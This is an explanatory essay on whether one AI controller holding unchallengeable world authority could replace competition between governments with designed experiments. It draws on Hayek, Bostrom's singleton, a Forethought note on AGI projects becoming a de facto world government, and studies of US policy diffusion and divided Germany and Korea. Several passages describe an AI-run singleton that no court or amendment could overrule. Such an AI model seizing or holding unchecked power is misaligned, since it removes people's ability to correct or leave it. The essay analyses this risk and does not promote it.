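# Could one AI controller replace competition between governments with designed experiments?

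## What do rival governments discover, and what would replace them?

Governments tax, police, school and insure people in different ways, and no body has the power to make them all do it the same way. *Jurisdictional competition* is rivalry between governments that set their own rules and can lose people, money, standing or power to one another. This rivalry produces knowledge as a by-product. When neighbouring countries have different pension schemes or drug laws, anybody can compare the results, and a government can copy what worked next door without going through the failures itself. The *discovery function* of this rivalry is to produce, compare and spread institutions whose merits nobody could have known in advance.

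*Learning through Institutional Competition* (Wohlgemuth, 2007) cites David Hume, who wrote in 1742 that nothing favours learning more than a number of neighbouring independent states joined by trade and politics. Hume's example was ancient Greece, where each small city produced its own artists and philosophers, and their disputes sharpened people's wits.

Suppose a single AI system, or a group acting through one, held final authority everywhere, so that no other body could overrule it and nobody could move out of its reach. This *controller* would end competition between governments as soon as it took power. It could still run experiments, perhaps far better ones than any ministry runs today. How much of the lost competition they could replace depends on what that competition does.

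### Why a contest teaches anybody anything

The best-known answer comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who was writing about firms rather than governments. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, the English text of a lecture he gave in Kiel in 1968, Hayek (2002) observed that nobody would hold a race, an examination or a poetry prize if they knew the winner beforehand. He thought the same was true of markets. Economic theory had treated competition as if everyone already knew which goods were scarce and what buyers wanted, but if they did, competing would be a waste of effort. Competition, he wrote, is "important only because and insofar as its outcomes are unpredictable". It also has to disappoint some people, because a process that confirmed every plan would have revealed nothing.

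Hayek concluded from this that nobody can test the merits of competition in the cases where it matters. To measure what share of the possible discoveries a contest makes, an observer would already need to know them all, and then the contest would be pointless. Observers can only check whether societies that rely on competition discover more than societies that do not. Hayek thought the history of civilisation had settled this in competition's favour, but the evidence is thin because it comes from comparing a few societies that differ in many other ways. The comparison also requires at least two societies. A world under one controller could compare itself only with its own past, and could not easily learn what it had lost by ending rivalry.

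Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, objected that if nobody can foresee what innovations will lead to, that ignorance weakens the case for leaving competition free as much as it supports it.

Hayek also distinguished organisations from markets. An organisation, such as a firm, uses its resources to serve a single ranking of ends, and only what its managers know can affect its decisions. A market has no such ranking, so participants can use their own knowledge for their own ends. A controller that decided everything would turn the world into one organisation in this sense. If it instead let shops and factories compete, Hayek's discovery procedure would keep working for goods and services, and would stop only for the rules under which people trade and live.

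### Four steps

Wohlgemuth thinks the argument carries over from firms to governments, because a law is a guess about how to solve a problem, and no ruler or majority can be sure beforehand that it will work. Elections test such guesses slowly. A parliament may debate ten pension schemes, but the country runs one at a time and learns from each only after living under it. Several jurisdictions can try several schemes at once. Vanberg and Kerber (1994), in *Institutional Competition Among Jurisdictions*, used terms from evolutionary biology to describe the same process, in which jurisdictions differ in their rules, the rules that help their users attract labour and capital become more common, and new variants keep appearing.

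Splitting competition between governments into four steps makes it easier to compare with a controller. *Variation* means that different governments use different arrangements in the same period. A *verdict* means that people judge the arrangements by their results, and that their judgement helps or harms the government responsible. *Spread* means that other governments adopt the arrangements that did well. *Correction* means that a government that persists with a bad arrangement loses the ability to continue it, even if it never admits the mistake.

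People can deliver the verdict by voting or legislating for a change, which Vanberg and Kerber call political selection, or by moving to another jurisdiction, which is called *exit*. Exit protects the person who leaves and signals that something is wrong. The classic model of exit, in Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), is older than Hayek's lecture. Households in the model choose a town as shoppers choose goods, by its schools, golf course or beach, and their decision to move or stay replaces the market test of willingness to buy. Tiebout made the severe assumptions that people move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from and live on dividends, so that no job ties them down. He also held each town's pattern of taxes and services more or less fixed. Wohlgemuth objects that such a world has nothing left to discover, because households sort themselves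 among known options and nobody invents a new one.

Exit is a less effective check on governments in practice than in Tiebout's model. People lose far more by changing country than by changing shops, because they leave property behind and their skills and local knowledge are worth less elsewhere. Vanberg and Kerber reply that a few mobile residents can put pressure on governments, as a few price-conscious customers do on sellers, and that capital moves more easily than its owners. Residents who never move can still hold their own government to the standard of its neighbours, which economists call yardstick competition.

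Vanberg and Kerber add two warnings about the results of competition. People act on the success they perceive, which they may misjudge, and the rules of the competition determine what counts as success. A firm could prosper by burning down its rivals' factories if the law allowed it, so survival alone never shows that the survivor is any good. This applies at least as strongly to states, some of which have outlasted their neighbours by conquering them.

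Hayek thought that competition shows people better ways of doing things, but that these spread in good part because it also forces everyone whose income depends on the market to adopt them. He considered this a major reason why people dislike competition. Vanberg and Kerber see the same pressure among governments in the 1980s, when some jurisdictions tried deregulation and privatisation and others copied them to compete for investment and jobs. Wohlgemuth cautions that an institution copied from elsewhere often clashes with local legal traditions, so successful imitators usually have to invent something as well.

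### States as laboratories

American lawyers and economists tend to sum this up by calling states laboratories, an image that comes from a Supreme Court case about ice. A 1925 Oklahoma law required a licence to manufacture and sell ice. Ernest Liebmann had none and challenged the law, and the Court sided with him in 1932, according to Teaching American History's *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*. The country was in the Depression, and he doubted that anybody understood the economy well enough to plan it, calling the social sciences "largely uncharted seas". He therefore wanted states to be free to try things. In a federal system, he wrote, "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory" and experiment "without risk to the rest of the country".

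The comparison of states to laboratories rests on several assumptions. One is that a failed policy harms only the state that tried it, which is closer to the truth for ice licences than for bank regulation or epidemics. Another is that what works in one state will tend to work in another. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, call this belief fundamental, since scientists would gain little from experiments whose results held in only one laboratory. The comparison also leaves out the controls that make laboratory experiments informative. Nobody assigns laws to American states at random, and the states that adopt a law usually differ from those that do not.

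Cai and Treisman also dispute an implication they see in the image, that a country without self-governing states can experiment only on its whole population at once. Centralised governments often vary their policies by region. Even Stalin's regime provided schooling in local languages in the non-Russian republics. Whether one government experiments more or less than many therefore depends on incentives, and Cai and Treisman use a model of elections to answer that question.

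"This Court has the power to prevent an experiment", Brandeis reminded his colleagues, who had just used it. American states were laboratories only as far as the Court allowed, and Brandeis could only ask it to use that power sparingly. A controller would have the same power, but no later Court could reverse its decisions, and it could block any constitutional amendment meant to do so.

### One decision-maker at the top

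The usual name for this situation is a *singleton*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart, or even a self-enforcing moral code that everyone follows. A controller is a singleton in which an AI system, or a group acting through one, holds the authority.

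*AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research group Forethought, describes one way this could happen. Whoever first builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) has to decide what rules it will follow. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say on those rules. If AI then improved very fast, the board could become a de facto world government before anyone had planned for one. The note treats this outcome as uncertain, because it would depend on how fast, prolonged and concentrated the progress was, and because rival states might use threats to force their way in. It tentatively recommends, among other things, a binding agreement to renegotiate the project's governance after some years, which would build in a chance to correct it.

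Bostrom did not think singletons were bad in themselves. Rivalry between states produces arms races as well as lessons, and a single authority could stop the arms races. But he worried about making everything depend on one authority, because a world of many states has ways to limit the damage when one of them goes wrong. If a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, competitors may overtake it, other states may invade or intervene, and some of its people may emigrate. Science and technology may also come in from abroad, and the example of more flourishing societies may inspire reform or revolution at home.

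In terms of the four steps, emigration is a verdict, foreign science and foreign examples are spread, and being overtaken or invaded is a rough kind of correction. Invasions also ruin countries, so not all of these mechanisms are desirable, but none of them needs the failing government's consent. A government can close its borders and censor the news, but it cannot order its neighbours to stop growing. Bostrom wrote that these mechanisms would not operate in a bad singleton.

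He replied to his own worry in one bracketed sentence, suggesting that a good singleton could lower this risk by choosing to keep a variety of societies and regions going inside its domain, which he called an "internal ecology". The mechanisms on his list restrain bad governments, but this substitute would exist only if the singleton were good enough to want it. The reply does cover the important case of a controller with decent aims but mistaken beliefs about how to reach them. Such a controller would want to know if its farm policy was failing, and a region that farmed differently could show it.

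Bostrom also remarked that a superintelligent singleton might use evolutionary algorithms to increase its internal diversity, if that helped it achieve its goals. An evolutionary algorithm searches for solutions by generating many candidates, scoring them, keeping and varying the best, and repeating. Whoever runs it normally supplies the scoring rule, or "fitness function". Rival governments also produce variation, but no one party writes their scoring rule, although some have more say in it than others. A singleton would write the rule alone. Bostrom counted this as an advantage, because unguided evolution can lead to terrible outcomes and a singleton could change the fitness function to prevent them.

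### Experiments from the inside

An *internal experiment* is a test that the controller runs inside its own domain, and it can take three forms. In a randomised trial, the controller chooses at random which people or places get a policy and compares them with those that don't, so a large difference in results probably comes from the policy. British pilot schemes are similar. Cai and Treisman mention one that tested financial incentives to stay in school in 15 areas. A controller could choose its 15 areas at random from a longer list and compare them with the rest. If it liked the result, it would move to a *roll-out*, extending the policy from the trial sites to the whole territory.

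A simulation tests a policy on a computer model of a society. A controller might give a million software agents jobs, savings and a proposed pension rule, simulate fifty years in an afternoon, and count how many agents retire poor.

The controller can let one region live under different rules and observe the results, without having to choose the region by lottery or set an end date. In the 1970s, Leonid Brezhnev's government let Soviet Georgia try Hungarian-style farm management. Cai and Treisman report that output rose spectacularly, that the reform spread to other parts of the republic, and that it became the model for new farming associations across the Soviet Union in 1982.

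All three forms supply variation, and the Georgian case suggests that a policy can spread quickly when a central authority likes its results. The objections concern how results are judged and how errors are corrected. The controller's aims stay fixed, because an experiment can rank policies by how well they serve an aim without showing whether anyone should pursue it. No evaluator is independent, because every judge of the results depends on the controller for standards, information and survival, and the controller can end any trial it dislikes. Errors in the controller's objective stay hidden, because a policy that serves a mistaken objective well will look like a success in every trial scored by that objective.

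## How well do rival governments learn from one another?

The objections to a controller's experiments matter less if rival governments learn badly too. To copy a success, officials have to notice what happened elsewhere, judge it correctly and act on it, and they can fail at each step. The fullest record of how they behave comes from the American states, whose laws are dated. The states also share a constitution, a currency and a language, so if governments learn from one another anywhere, they should do so there.

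### Whom the states copy

DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, followed 602 laws through the 48 contiguous states from the 1950s to 2020. Political scientists had already catalogued 549 of them, and economists had evaluated the other 53. For each law, DellaVigna and Kim asked which earlier adopters best predict the next one: nearby states, states with a similar population and economy, states that vote the same way, or states run by the same party.

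Simply counting the neighbours that have a law would mislead, because once most states have it, most neighbours do too. DellaVigna and Kim instead took the 15 states nearest to a state that had not yet adopted, and calculated how unusual their record would be if adoption were random:

p = P(fewer adopters among the 15) − P(more adopters among the 15)

The measure, p, runs from −1 to +1. Suppose 16 states have a law. If 5 of them are among a state's 15 nearest, p is 0.01, about what chance would produce. If 10 are, p is 0.998. DellaVigna and Kim built the same measure for the other kinds of similarity and put all the measures into one regression, which predicts whether a state adopts a particular law in a given year. The measures share a scale, so a larger coefficient means a stronger predictor.

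| Similarity to earlier adopters | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Population and economy | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Republican vote share | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Party running the state government | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

The last row applies to states where one party holds the governorship and both houses of the legislature. In the 2010s a state had roughly a 5 per cent chance of adopting a given law in a given year. The coefficient of 0.64 means that the odds nearly doubled, raising that chance to about 9 per cent, when earlier adoption had been concentrated among states run by the same party. In the 1970s the same pattern raised the odds by about an eighth, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

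DellaVigna and Kim illustrated the change by simulating the spread of a law that California introduces in 2000. When they use coefficients from the 1990s, the law spreads through the West. When they use coefficients from the 2010s, it spreads to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, while nearby Utah and Arizona become less likely to adopt it.

Voters in these states may want the same things. To check, DellaVigna and Kim controlled for survey measures of voters' policy views, and for migration between states as a rough guide to how information travels. These controls weakened the effects of distance and vote share, but the coefficient on party control barely moved, from 0.58 to 0.55. DellaVigna and Kim also looked at what happens when one party takes full control of a divided state government. In the four years after the 118 such switches between 1990 and 2020, the chance of adopting laws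 that leaned the new government's way rose by about two percentage points relative to laws that leaned the other way. The 141 switches between 1950 and 1989 had no such effect.

When the federal government first offered states Medicaid, its health insurance programme for the poor, in 1966, it paid between 50 and 83 per cent of the cost. Twenty-six states joined within a year and nearly all within four, and how a state voted did not predict when it joined. The expansion of Medicaid that began in 2014 was more generous, since Washington paid the whole cost for newly eligible people until 2016 and 90 per cent afterwards. Republican-voting states joined late or stayed out, although a larger share of their residents stood to gain. The states that stayed out were turning down a nearly free programme that their residents needed more than most, so they were hardly acting on their neighbours' results.

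DellaVigna and Kim stress that most of this evidence is descriptive. Nearby states may adopt the same law because they learn from each other, because they compete, or because the same lobbyist visited both. The study of party switches comes closer to showing a cause, but it measures the effect of party control, not of learning.

### Whether success spreads

Copying a neighbour or an ally could still be a sensible way to learn, because the experience of similar states is a better guide than that of very different ones. If states are learning, we would expect them to copy successful policies more often than failed ones.

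Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, found that US states learned from one another in at least one programme. The Children's Health Insurance Program gave states federal money to insure children and some freedom over how to do it, and Volden studied the changes they made between 1998 and 2001. For each pair of states in each year, he checked whether one had moved towards the other's policy and whether that policy had been succeeding. States were more likely to copy states with successful policies than states with failing ones. Evidence of success had more influence when a change cut costs than when it raised them, and when legislatures rather than agencies made the change. States also copied others that resembled them in politics, population and budget.

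This is the best evidence that states work as laboratories, but it covers one programme over four years, with federal money behind it and a fairly obvious measure of success. Evidence from a wider range of policies is less encouraging. DellaVigna and Kim could not observe whether most of the 602 laws they studied worked, but where economists had evaluated a policy, they could separate those with good effects from those with null, harmful or mixed effects. Since 2000, adoption by states under the same party has predicted the spread of both groups about equally well, with coefficients of 0.59 for the policies that worked and 0.62 for the rest. The comparison is rough, with fewer than 20 policies in each group, but it gives no sign that successful policies spread in a less partisan way.

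Governments that seem to learn from one another may be acting independently. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) compared a model in which governments learn from one another's experiments with one in which each learns only from its own. The two models produced such similar patterns of adoption that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments that ignored each other. For example, two states with the same problem may adopt the same policy a few years apart, and the later one would appear to have copied the earlier one.

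Butler, Volden and colleagues (2017), in *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, ran experiments within national surveys of American municipal officials. They described other cities' zoning and home foreclosure policies and offered officials the chance to learn more. Officials who were ideologically opposed to a policy were relatively unwilling to learn about it, but became more willing when the description stressed that it had succeeded or that officials of their own party had adopted it elsewhere. Officials inclined to favour a policy were less willing to learn about it from the opposing party. Evidence of success can therefore overcome ideological resistance to learning, at least in a survey. In practice, officials may never see that evidence, and those who read about a policy may still not adopt it.

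Officials may also learn how a policy affects their chances of re-election rather than whether it works. Gilardi (2010) examined how national governments responded to cuts in unemployment benefits abroad. Right-wing governments were more likely than left-wing ones to imitate the cuts when other countries' experience suggested that a government could make them and still win re-election. Left-wing governments were less likely to imitate cuts that appeared to go with higher unemployment.

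### Who runs the experiments

Tyler and Gerken (2021), in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy*, doubt the assumption behind the laboratory image, that state governments want to experiment. State governments are short of money and staff, and their officials gain little from successful innovations. Each state also has reason to *free-ride* by letting others pay for experiments and copying what they find. Tyler and Gerken credit much of the innovation that does occur to networks of interest groups, activists and funders, which draft a policy and promote it in many states. They conclude that courts should set ground rules for competition between these networks instead of trying to protect states' independence.

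Their account fits the partisan pattern that DellaVigna and Kim found, since a network that works with one party will place its bills where that party governs. DellaVigna and Kim mention the American Legislative Exchange Council, which supplies ready-made bills to state legislators, as one possible source of the pattern, though they did not test it. If private networks invent most new policies, a controller that left them alone would keep much of what the states provide. But the networks depend on having 50 legislatures to approach. A group turned away in Texas can try Connecticut, whereas a refusal from a single controller would be final.

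Philosophers have recently asked more broadly whether dividing power produces knowledge. Da Silva (2025), in *The Epistemic Case for Federalism*, concluded that every leading argument that it does has serious drawbacks, and that even the best do not strongly support federalism. The article's accepted manuscript, *Epistemic Aspects of Federal (and Non-Federal) Governance*, reviews the evidence. Many state legislators have short sessions, low pay and little time to study alternatives. Federal agencies draft model laws for states and sometimes write the laws themselves, so some apparent state experiments began in Washington. Public outcry has spread policies on the death penalty and missing children, whether or not there was evidence they were needed. Da Silva cites a study of major health policies that found learning in one case out of six, and Jacob Grumbach's finding that a policy's success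 has little to do with whether it spreads.

Politicians also learn from experiments what they can exploit. Da Silva, drawing on the legal scholar Michael Livermore, argues that opponents of a good policy can study its trial in another state to find out how best to attack it. More experiments therefore produce more of both useful and harmful knowledge, and the harmful kind may spread faster.

Da Silva then compares federal countries with others. In a federation such as the United States, Germany or Australia, at least two levels of government each have the final say over some subject. In a unitary state such as France, one body has the final say over everything. The United Kingdom is in between, because its central government has granted powers to other bodies and can revoke them. Da Silva thinks this middle arrangement can provide most of what people want from federal experiments, while letting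 the central government stop a disastrous local policy or extend a good one. In a federation, a state can refuse a policy even after seeing it succeed next door. Da Silva found little evidence that voters or officials are more competent in federal countries, though good comparative studies are scarce.

This argument could be used to support a controller, which would be the strongest possible central backstop, but the central governments Da Silva has in mind answer to voters and have other countries next to them. If British ministers misjudge a Scottish policy, a later government can reverse them, and better results in Ireland or Denmark can embarrass them. Da Silva's comparison is about how a country should divide power among its parts, and does not cover a world with no governments outside the centre. He also finds the arguments from competition the hardest to rebut. People who can move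 have a reason to find out how other places are run, even if legislators learn nothing.

### Comparisons nobody designed

The American evidence covers modest differences in law between similar places. The case for rivalry is strongest where governments have differed over how to run an entire society, and armies rather than researchers created the two clearest comparisons.

Germany had one economy until 1945, and before the war income per person was roughly equal in the parts that became communist and capitalist. The victors divided the country into occupation zones, and by 1949 there were two states, one with a planned economy under a single party and one with private ownership and contested elections. About three million people left the east before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. According to the German government, output per person in the east was about 43 per cent of the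 western level at reunification in 1990 and about 75 per cent in 2018. The 1990 figure probably overstates the gap under communism, because many eastern factories failed within months of switching to the West German mark.

Korea was a Japanese colony until the United States and the Soviet Union divided it in 1945. The north had most of the heavy industry, and by many estimates it kept pace with the south until about the early 1970s. By 2000, income per person was $16,100 in the south and about $1,000 in the north, according to Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson in *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (2005). They argued that institutions must explain the difference, since the two halves shared a geography, a culture and a history. South Korea's central bank estimated that the north's income per person in 2023 was roughly a thirtieth of the south's. The north's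 government publishes so little that outsiders have to estimate its income, but no plausible error would close the gap.

A single government ruling all of Korea in 1948 could have tested economic planning by running planned and private farms side by side. To reproduce the actual comparison between North and South, it would have had to hand half the country to people who rejected its authority, let them raise an army, and close the border so that nobody could leave the half that was doing worse. It would then no longer have been a single government. Most rulers would not have seen the need for an experiment either, since the founders of both Korean states were sure they already knew whether to plan the economy.

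The trial would also have failed because of its timing. A planner who reviewed the results in 1965 would have found two poor regions growing at similar rates, with the north ahead in industry, and might well have extended central planning to the whole peninsula. A planner who waited until the 1990s would have seen a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people in the north, but any decent planner would have ended the trial long before then. No decent planner would have designed this experiment at all, because North Koreans never agreed to take part and the knowledge gained could not justify the harm to them.

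Divided countries such as Germany and Korea provide limited evidence about which system of government works better, because there are only a handful of them and nobody assigned the systems at random. In *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (2020), Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann showed that the areas on either side of the later border already differed socially and economically before the war. They also pointed out that the occupying powers treated the two sides differently, and that the people who fled west, about a fifth of the eastern population, were not a random sample of it. The Soviet Union stripped factories from its zone, while American aid went to the west. The Korean comparison is also affected by outside events, since North Korea lost its main patron when the Soviet Union collapsed and has lived under heavy sanctions.

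These differences could explain part of each gap, but they are less convincing as an explanation of a thirtyfold one, especially in Korea, where the side that is now poorer began with more industry. The harder problem is that property, trade, policing and party rule all changed together, so a reformer cannot learn from the comparison which of them mattered most. It is also weak evidence about democracy, because authoritarian governments ran South Korea for most of the period until 1987, while its economy was catching up with richer countries. A randomised trial answers a narrower question, but it can isolate the effect of a single policy far more reliably, and a planner could run hundreds of them.

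### What a controller would have to match

Of the four steps in the discovery function, rivalry between governments is best at variation. *From Backwaters to Major Policymakers* (Grumbach, 2018) found that American states' policies have grown further apart since the 1970s across 16 areas, so that a person's tax bill or right to an abortion depends increasingly on where they live. DellaVigna and Kim found that larger and richer states were no more likely than others to adopt a policy first. California led the list, but Connecticut was near the top and Texas and Florida were in the middle. A planner choosing pilot sites would probably not have guessed that order. Countries also differ in who holds final authority, which a controller could not vary without giving up some of its own.

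Competition between governments does not always show clearly what people think of their policies. People who left East Germany rejected its whole system, but American voters seldom judge a single law. Da Silva notes that incumbents tend to win whether or not they experiment, and that the division of powers makes it hard for voters to know whom to blame.

The spread of policies is the weakest step in competition between governments. States have adopted new laws faster since 2000, but the increase is mostly in laws that reach 11 to 20 states in their first ten years, and the share that reach more than 20 has not changed. Some laws that stop partway deserve to, but others, like the Medicaid expansion, stop because of party divisions. A single controller could adopt a policy everywhere immediately, so it should easily beat rival governments on this step, provided that it judged the policy correctly.

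Correction among the American states seems rare. The main database that DellaVigna and Kim used does not record repeals because they are so rare, though legislatures can amend a law or stop enforcing it. Between countries, correction can be drastic but still take decades. Most East Germans could watch West German television, and when Hungary opened its border in 1989, thousands of them left through it. East Germany ceased to exist within about a year. North Korea's rulers have sealed their population in more thoroughly, and have kept power for more than 75 years beside one of the most successful economies in the world. Rivalry did not rescue the people who live there, but it limited the failure to their half of the peninsula. If the same rulers had governed all of Korea, there would have been no South Korea for comparison, and people might have thought the north's poverty was the best that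 Korea could do.

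## Can one government experiment better than many?

The American states copy one another's successes so unreliably that two law professors have questioned why they need to be sovereign. In *Federalism: Some Notes on a National Neurosis* (1994), Edward Rubin and Malcolm Feeley traced American federalism to details of eighteenth-century colonial administration and thought that Americans praise it mainly to justify what they already have. Ballotpedia's *Arguments opposed to federalism* reproduces the passage, in which they call decentralisation "the only purpose states serve". A national government can decentralise whenever it likes, so on this view it could try different policies in fifty places without making them sovereign.

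### Delegation instead of rivalry

Rubin and Feeley distinguished decentralisation from federalism. Feeley (2012), in *The Political Theory of Federalism*, explains that in a decentralised state, unlike in a federation, the central government delegates powers for its own purposes and can take them back if it is dissatisfied with the results. For example, it might leave air pollution control to the states and, if they fail, set up regional bodies or a single national agency.

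Feeley thinks that by this definition the United States stopped being a federation long ago. Until the late 1960s, federal courts left state prisons to the states. Federal judges then began ordering detailed changes to them, although nobody had amended the Constitution. When Feeley wrote, 34 states had the death penalty and 16 had abolished it, but he attributed this to national disagreement. If the country ever agreed, Congress or the Supreme Court could settle the matter for every state.

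*Federal Laboratories of Democracy* (Wiseman and Owen, 2018) summarises the 1994 article as holding that federalism "only makes sense" when people in different regions want different things as a matter of rights. On this view, where they want the same thing, a national government can pick the most effective means and adapt them to local conditions. If Ohio and Oregon both want fewer road deaths, the federal government can try speed cameras in one and lower speed limits in the other, then keep whatever works. But if Oregon's voters think cameras violate a right to privacy that Ohio's voters do not recognise, counting road deaths will not settle the dispute.

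If the states have been using delegated powers all along, as Feeley reads American history, their poor record of copying successes counts against delegation too, which weakens his case. His best answer would be that Washington usually delegates without designing any experiment. Wiseman and Owen describe an exception in farming. After dust storms had stripped fields of topsoil, the Department of Agriculture built research stations in remote areas, used different conservation methods in different regions, and studied how to persuade farmers to adopt them. The programme has since produced hundreds of scientific papers. Wiseman and Owen say the federal government has money and the ability to coordinate, but they don't claim that any one level of government is always best at experimenting.

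*Federalism as Compared to What?*, by Feeley and Kesari, cites a study by the political scientist John Gerring and his colleagues, who compared more than 70 countries and found that unitary ones did better on nearly all their measures, including bureaucratic quality, infant mortality and illiteracy. But Gerring's unitary category also included proportional representation and strong parties, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered. Feeley and Kesari concede that such studies have too few countries to separate all the plausible causes. Moreover, infant mortality measures how well a country is run, and a country can be well run while discovering very little.

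The argument's weak point is that it depends on the central government wanting to delegate. National politicians gain power by keeping decisions for themselves, and interest groups that have won in Washington prefer uniform rules to a patchwork. A central government can also take back the powers it delegates. Feeley and Kesari report that Sweden's parliament widened local governments' powers to tax and spend in 1991, and that national control grew again when the economy weakened a few years later. Feeley writes of Spain's autonomous regions that "what can be given away can be taken back". He means this as a description of good management, but a central government could use the same power to end a regional experiment that embarrassed it.

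### Why neighbours wait for each other

Economists had formally modelled free-riding long before Tyler and Gerken complained of it. Susan Rose-Ackerman's *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980), a pioneering model, showed that local governments acting separately can also waste effort by repeating each other's trials. Koleman Strumpf's *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (2002) also has neighbours free-riding on one another's trials. But Strumpf assumed that a central government must have the same policy everywhere, which Cai and Treisman dispute, so the central government in his model could try only one policy at a time.

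Ken Kollman, John Miller and Scott Page, in *Decentralization and the Search for Policy Solutions* (2000), compared a single organisation that searches for a policy by sophisticated methods with several smaller ones that search in parallel, each in its own way. Cai and Treisman reply that even the most centralised state can order its agents to search in parallel by different methods, so the comparison is between search strategies, not between centralised and decentralised government. A central government could do this, but somebody there has to choose the methods, and can only choose from those that occur to them. An AI controller could set a thousand copies of itself to work on a problem, but if the copies reasoned alike, they would tend to miss the same answers.

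The case for disorder has a recent model of its own. Solferino (2026), in *An analytical model of Disequilibrium and decentralized productive Exploration*, imagines firms that guess where the best opportunities lie. Each firm's error costs output, but a spread of guesses also means that somebody may stumble on something good. Writing v for the spread of guesses, welfare is

W = −v + γΩ(v)

where Ω, the benefit of exploration, rises with the spread and γ is its weight. Under suitable conditions an economy with persistent disagreement beats a perfectly coordinated one. Solferino assumes the benefit of exploration rather than deriving it, however, and the model has a single best amount of spread. A controller that knew this amount could simply order it.

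A wider variety of policies is not always more useful. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models districts that choose which policy to try as well as whether to try one. The best plan for everyone would have the districts try fairly similar policies, so that each could use the others' discoveries. Left to themselves, however, districts pick policies that their neighbours would not want to copy, so that the neighbours have to run their own trials. In a 2012 draft, Callander and Harstad found that this distortion grows as the districts become more alike. If real governments behave this way, some of the policy variation that rivalry produces serves only to discourage copying.

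Their remedy is for a central government to impose one policy on every district after the trials. This is clumsy because it ignores differences between districts, but it gives each district a reason to try something the median voter would like, in the hope that the centre will choose it. Callander and Harstad, in *Incentives to Experiment in Federal Systems*, found partial centralisation best, with the states in control at the start. In both versions, several governments still choose their own experiments.

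### Three districts and an untried policy

Cai and Treisman built the fullest comparison, a model of a country with three districts that have equal numbers of voters. Each district can keep its present policy, which everyone understands and which is worth zero, or try a new one. A new policy succeeds with probability q, and the district gains S. Otherwise it fails, and the district loses F. Everybody sees the results after one period, and in a second period each district keeps what worked, copies a neighbour's success or returns to the old policy. A copied success is worth γS, where γ runs from 0 (a success is worth nothing elsewhere) to 1 (it is worth just as much). Voters weight the second period by δ relative to the first.

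Everything turns on what Cai and Treisman call the risk ratio,

μ = (1 − q)F / qS

which is the expected loss from a trial divided by its expected gain, within one period. If μ is 1 or less, trials pay for themselves at once and every kind of government runs them. Above 1, a trial loses on average while it lasts and is worth running only for what it teaches.

A district deciding for itself will run a trial that nobody else is running if μ ≤ 1 + δ. A planner who adds up the welfare of all three districts wants at least one trial if μ ≤ 1 + δ(1 + 2γ). The 2γ term reflects the value of a discovery to the two districts that did not make it, which a district deciding for itself ignores.

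For example, let q = 0.25, S = 10 and F = 6. Lessons transfer perfectly between districts, the two periods count equally, and each district that experiments tries a different policy. The risk ratio is 4.5 / 2.5 = 1.8.

During the trial, a district's expected payoff is 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 6 = −2. In the second period, it has a one-in-four chance of a policy worth 10, or 2.5 on average. A district experimenting alone therefore gains 0.5 on average, so it chooses to experiment.

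Its two neighbours risk nothing and can copy any success, which is worth 2.5 to each. The three districts together get 0.5 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 5.5.

A second district now considers running its own trial. The chance that at least one of the two trials succeeds is 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375, worth 4.375 to every district. After paying 2 for its trial, the second district would net 2.375. Waiting gives it 2.5, so it waits, and so does the third district.

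A planner adds up all three districts. With k trials the total is

30 × (1 − 0.75^k) − 2k

because a single success is worth 10 in each of three districts and each trial costs 2. One trial gives 7.5 − 2 = 5.5, two give 13.1 − 4 = 9.1 and three give 17.3 − 6 = 11.3. The planner runs all three and doubles the total.

Each district gets about 3.8 under the planner's scheme, more than any of them gets when they act separately, so even the free-riders would vote for it. The districts could therefore reach the same result without a common government if they had an enforceable treaty. Each would be tempted to break the treaty, because it would get 4.4 by waiting while the other two experiment.

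The planner's advantage depends heavily on how well one district's results apply in another. If a success copied from another district is worth less than about 46 per cent of a district's own, all three districts experiment unprompted and the planner cannot improve on them. Brandeis's idea of states as laboratories assumes that one state's results hold in others, but the same belief makes each state want another to go first.

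### Too few trials and too many

Cai and Treisman use the planner only as a benchmark. The central governments in their model are democracies, in which two candidates each promise a set of policies for the three districts, and whoever wins two districts wins the election. A candidate, unlike the planner, can therefore ignore one district. The table shows how the number of trials changes as the loss from failure rises and the other numbers stay fixed, with the expected total for all three districts in brackets.

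| Cost of a failure, F | Each district decides | Planner | Elected central government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 (5.5) | 3 (11.3) | 3 (11.3) |
| 8 | 0 (0) | 3 (6.8) | 2 on average (5.7) |
| 14 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 1 on average (−1.1) |

When a failure causes a loss of 14, a trial leaves the country 0.5 worse off on average over the two periods, because the host district loses 5.5 and the other two gain 2.5 each. The planner therefore runs no trials. But a candidate who promises to hold a trial in one district wins the votes of the other two, leaving the voters outside that majority to bear the risk. A rival can beat this platform by proposing trials in two districts, since the original host and the remaining district both gain from the second trial. A promise of no trials then beats the two-trial platform. Because every platform can be beaten, both candidates choose at random, and the country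 runs one trial on average. Cai and Treisman call this the risk-taking effect.

At a cost of 8, the same calculation gives too few trials. The planner wants three, but any two districts would rather have the third take the risk alone than take part themselves, so candidates choose fewer.

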